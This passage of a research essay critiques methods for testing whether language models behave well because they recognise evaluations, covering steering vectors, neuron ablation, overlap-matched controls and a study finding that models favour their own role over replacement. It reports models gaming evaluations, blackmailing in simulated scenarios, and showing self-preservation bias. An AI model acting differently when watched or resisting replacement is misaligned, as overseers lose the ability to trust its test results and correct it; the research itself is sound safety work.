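The vectors may also have suppressed different kinds of recognition. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On prompts from the FORTRESS safety benchmark, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability. If these remarks influence the answer, suppressing thoughts about ability tests would make the model refuse more, and suppressing thoughts about boundary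 tests would make it refuse less. But the remarks may only reflect what the model was already likely to do.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested seems to have little effect on its answers. In *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, researchers inserted such remarks into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, and let the models continue. The distribution of answers changed only slightly, which agrees with what Feng and colleagues found when they ablated neurons. The remarks are therefore a poor measure of whether an ablation has removed what affects the answers.

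Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 at a middle layer using autoencoder features and contrasting prompts, including some from Hua's research. Hua reports that steering made the model talk less about tests but hardly changed its misalignment. Hua tentatively suggests that Anthropic had stopped training on artificial temptations resembling its evaluations, so Opus 4.5's good behavior depended less on thinking about tests.

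A commenter replying to Hua suggests a less reassuring interpretation, in which steering may have made the model less willing to say controversial things or describe its own reasons without removing its recognition of tests. Hua answers that vectors built from contrasting prompts should affect spoken and unspoken recognition together, which is plausible but needs a test. Until then, the Opus result could mean that the model behaves well regardless of tests or that steering failed to remove its recognition of them.

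### A bookshelf vector in GLM-5

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team, led by Bloom, repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. The team published the results in April 2026 as *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. It used a simulated scenario in which a model has a chance to blackmail someone.

Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the post, describes a control vector built from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. This vector reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent talk of being evaluated.

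The team steered all layers at once and used math and tool-use benchmarks to check that the model still worked. Steering every layer can severely disrupt a model. When Feng and colleagues tried it on QwQ-32B, the output became incoherent, so they steered only six layers. But general damage wouldn't explain why opposite shelf directions had opposite effects in GLM-5.

The result shows that a change in blackmail isn't evidence that a vector works through test recognition, but it leaves open whether test recognition influences blackmail. The shelf vector also changed how often the model talked about being evaluated, in the direction one would expect if test recognition discourages blackmail. It may have been a poor control because it altered what it was supposed to leave unchanged.

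Researchers could investigate this with a few hundred unrelated vectors. If blackmail changed only when a vector altered test recognition, that would support a causal role for recognition. If many vectors changed blackmail but left recognition alone, direct effects would better explain the result. In the reported data, one vector reduced talk of tests but also reduced misconduct in responses that didn't mention tests, which is hard to fit into a simple account. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations.

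In *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a random vector left the model's behavior near its baseline, while steering toward the idea of a human grader reduced misalignment. If the GLM-5 team had used only random vectors as controls, its awareness vectors might have looked much more specific than they were.

### A model whose response to tests is known

Nobody knows how Claude or GLM-5 would behave if it truly failed to recognize a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to behave in a known way when it doesn't think it is being tested. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in real use, and that a particular cue always indicates an evaluation. They then trained it to follow this pattern.

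Steering toward deployment made the model write code as if it were deployed, even when the evaluation cue was present. Hua reports that steering in the opposite direction also worked, which counts against general damage. Damage might make the model omit type hints, but it wouldn't make the model add them where it normally leaves them out. The researchers also built the vector from the original model, before it had learned to add type hints during evaluation, so the vector couldn't have picked them up from the training data.

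This is the clearest of the three cases, but type hints were an easy habit to isolate. They have little to do with refusing harmful requests, so a vector can pass this test and still overlap with refusal. Feng and colleagues steered QwQ-32B with a vector built from the same kind of prompt pairs. On SorryBench, the share of runs in which the model talked about tests fell from 9.2% to 3.5%, and the refusal rate fell from 59.4% to 51.7%. The type-hint experiment makes it more credible that the vector changes test recognition, but it doesn't show how much of the 7.7-point fall in refusal resulted from that change.

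Researchers can also use a model's known habits to check whether a removal worked. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use more type hints in evaluations, then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of being tested. A Nemotron model from Nvidia still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations than in real use. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 points.

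*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports that the models trained by Hua's team normally verbalised nearly all their awareness of being evaluated, but left much of it unstated when they had to answer immediately. Researchers could train a copy of the model they want to study to show a similar harmless habit when it recognises a test. If the habit survives ablation of the self-model, other behaviour that depends on recognising tests may survive too. But training the habit could change how the model represents tests, so the result might not apply to the original.

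### When the apparent confound is the effect

Protecting the refusal component during an ablation removes a confound if the self-model and refusal overlap by accident. But if the self-model influences behavior by writing to the refusal direction, protecting it blocks the effect the researchers want to measure.

Both can be true at once. Suppose the self-model and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and each signal has a strength of 1. Later layers, which read refusal along the refusal direction, then receive 1 from the refusal signal and 0.3 from the self-model signal.

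| Intervention | Refusal readout | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0 |
| Ablate the self-model direction | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Ablate it but protect the refusal component | 1.30 | 0 |
| Subtract only the self-model's own signal | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The self-model contributes 0.30 in the unedited model. Plain ablation overstates this because it also removes 0.09 of the separate refusal signal. Protected ablation misses the contribution entirely. If the self-model were inactive on these prompts, plain ablation would still lower the readout by 0.09, all of it collateral damage, and protected ablation would be the right choice.

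Even an accidental overlap lets an active self-model influence refusal. Researchers therefore need to know how much of the signal they remove along the refusal direction came from the self-model, as well as whether training produced the overlap for a reason.

The neuron study has the same problem. Feng and colleagues attribute 48% to 57% of the fall in refusal to the selected neurons' writing along the refusal direction. Ablating 20,000 neurons lowered refusal by 9.3 points, about 4.5 of them through this route. The loss of test recognition can explain at most 4.8 points if the effect through this route is all collateral damage, and at most the full 9.3 if this route is entirely how test recognition produces refusal. The lower limit is zero in both cases because the neurons may also respond to things other than tests.

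A neuron might be active both when the model suspects a test and when a request is dangerous. Ablating it removes both influences on refusal, but only the suspicion of a test belongs to the self-model. Feng and colleagues' word analysis gives some reason to suspect such a mixture. Of 19 words typical of sentences about tests, 18 were also more common in reasoning that led to refusal. Ablating 1,000 neurons suppressed "boundaries" and "safeguards" along with "test". But these words are ambiguous, since a model can write about boundaries because it thinks someone is testing them.

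Researchers could separate the influences by presenting each harmful request once as a test and once as real use. In the test version, they would set the neurons to their activations from the real-use version instead of to an average value. The request is equally dangerous in both versions, so this edit would remove the influence of the test framing on the neurons and leave the influence of the danger mostly intact. This edit corresponds to the last row of the table.

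This experiment only works if the framing affects whether the model classifies the prompt as a test. If it classifies both versions as likely tests, the neurons' activity will hardly change, and the experiment will show no effect even if test recognition matters a great deal. The researchers would therefore also have to show that the framing changes a known habit, such as using type hints.

### A control with the same overlap

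Neurons strongly aligned with refusal were much rarer in Feng and colleagues' random control than among the neurons they selected, so the control can't show what happens when an unrelated edit disturbs refusal to the same extent.

For a single direction, one can construct a control with the right overlap. Let $w$ be the refusal direction, $c$ the cosine between $w$ and the self-model direction, and $t$ the direction of an unrelated concept, such as the weather, after subtracting any component along $w$. All three directions have length one. The control direction is

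$$v = c\,w + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;t$$

which also has a cosine of $c$ with refusal. With neurons, researchers could choose random sets whose combined output along the refusal direction is as strong as that of the selected set.

Suppose that a team runs this experiment and finds the following refusal rates.

| Edit | Refusal rate | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Random direction | 57% | 3 |
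| Unrelated direction with equal refusal overlap | 45% | 15 |
| Self-model direction | 40% | 20 |

With only the random control, which lowers refusal by 3 points, the team would attribute 17 of the 20 points to the self-model. The overlap-matched control lowers refusal by 15 points without removing the self-model, so at most 5 points are specific to the self-model. The 15 points already include general disturbance, so subtracting the random control's 3 points as well would count that disturbance twice.

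This limit depends on several assumptions:

- The control does no more damage than the self-model ablation does, apart from the loss of the self-model. If the control happens to be unusually harmful, the limit is too low.
- The two directions overlap equally with everything that refusal depends on, including other refusal directions, the recognition of harm and later layers. Matching a single cosine doesn't guarantee this.
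- The unrelated concept is neither part of the self-model nor a reason to refuse.
- Effects on the refusal rate add up. This may fail if many requests are close to the threshold for refusal.
- The self-model doesn't act through the overlap. If it does, some of the 15 points that the control reproduces may belong to the effect of interest, and 5 is no longer an upper limit.

The comparison also depends on how active the control is. In the calculation with a cosine of 0.3, ablating the self-model direction lowered the refusal readout by 0.39. Ablating a control with the same cosine to refusal would lower it by about 0.12 if the unrelated concept were inactive, and by about 0.40 if it were as active as the self-model. Subtracting the inactive control's effect leaves 0.27, close to the self-model's true contribution of 0.30, but subtracting the active control's effect leaves about zero. A control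 that matches both overlap and activity is therefore a strict test of specificity, but it can hide a real effect that passes through refusal.

Chance can also produce a difference of 5 points. With 100 independent requests per condition, the difference between 45% and 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. The team would need about 750 requests per condition for the 95% interval to exclude zero, although using the same requests in both conditions would usually reduce that number. They would also need several matched controls, since 40% would be unremarkable if some of them lowered refusal to 38%.

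### Evidence that needs no removal

Changing a model's role in the prompt doesn't edit its computation, so it can't cause this kind of collateral damage. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked 23 models to decide whether a new system should replace an old one (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Each model saw the same benchmark scores twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. They counted how often a model favored keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

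Most models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would do this 25% of the time, but it would argue against its own role just as often, and the researchers hardly ever saw that.

The decisions clearly depended on the assigned role, but the reason is uncertain. A model with no aversion to being replaced might still argue for the system it represents because it treats the role as an advocate's. Letting Qwen3-8B reason first also cut the rate from 85.6% to 41.6%, so answers given without reasoning may exaggerate the dependence.

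Combining this test with ablation would make each more informative. If ablating a self-model direction closed the gap between the two roles but left decisions in a neutral role unchanged, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. Damage to a preference for old or new systems would also be unlikely, because it should shift decisions in both roles in the same direction. A similar experiment on refusal would test whether ablation closes the gap in refusals between requests framed as tests and the same requests framed as real use.

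### What a defensible claim must report

A researcher who says that a model behaved well because of its self-model should report at least the following:

- how the researcher found the direction or neurons, and whether their effect on conduct influenced the choice;
- evidence that the self-model is gone, from newly trained probes and from a habit known to depend on it;
- separate rates for refusal, compliance and incoherent answers at several strengths, with the self-model amplified as well as suppressed;
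- tests of multi-step reasoning and harm recognition, because these can fail when simpler abilities survive;
- the fall in refusal both with and without protection of the refusal component, and what determines the activity along that component;
- results from several overlap-matched controls, including how active they were and whether they changed the self-model;
- an interval for the difference between the self-model ablation and those controls, rather than for the fall from baseline alone;
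- the assumptions behind the share attributed to the self-model, and how large or small that share could be if they are wrong.
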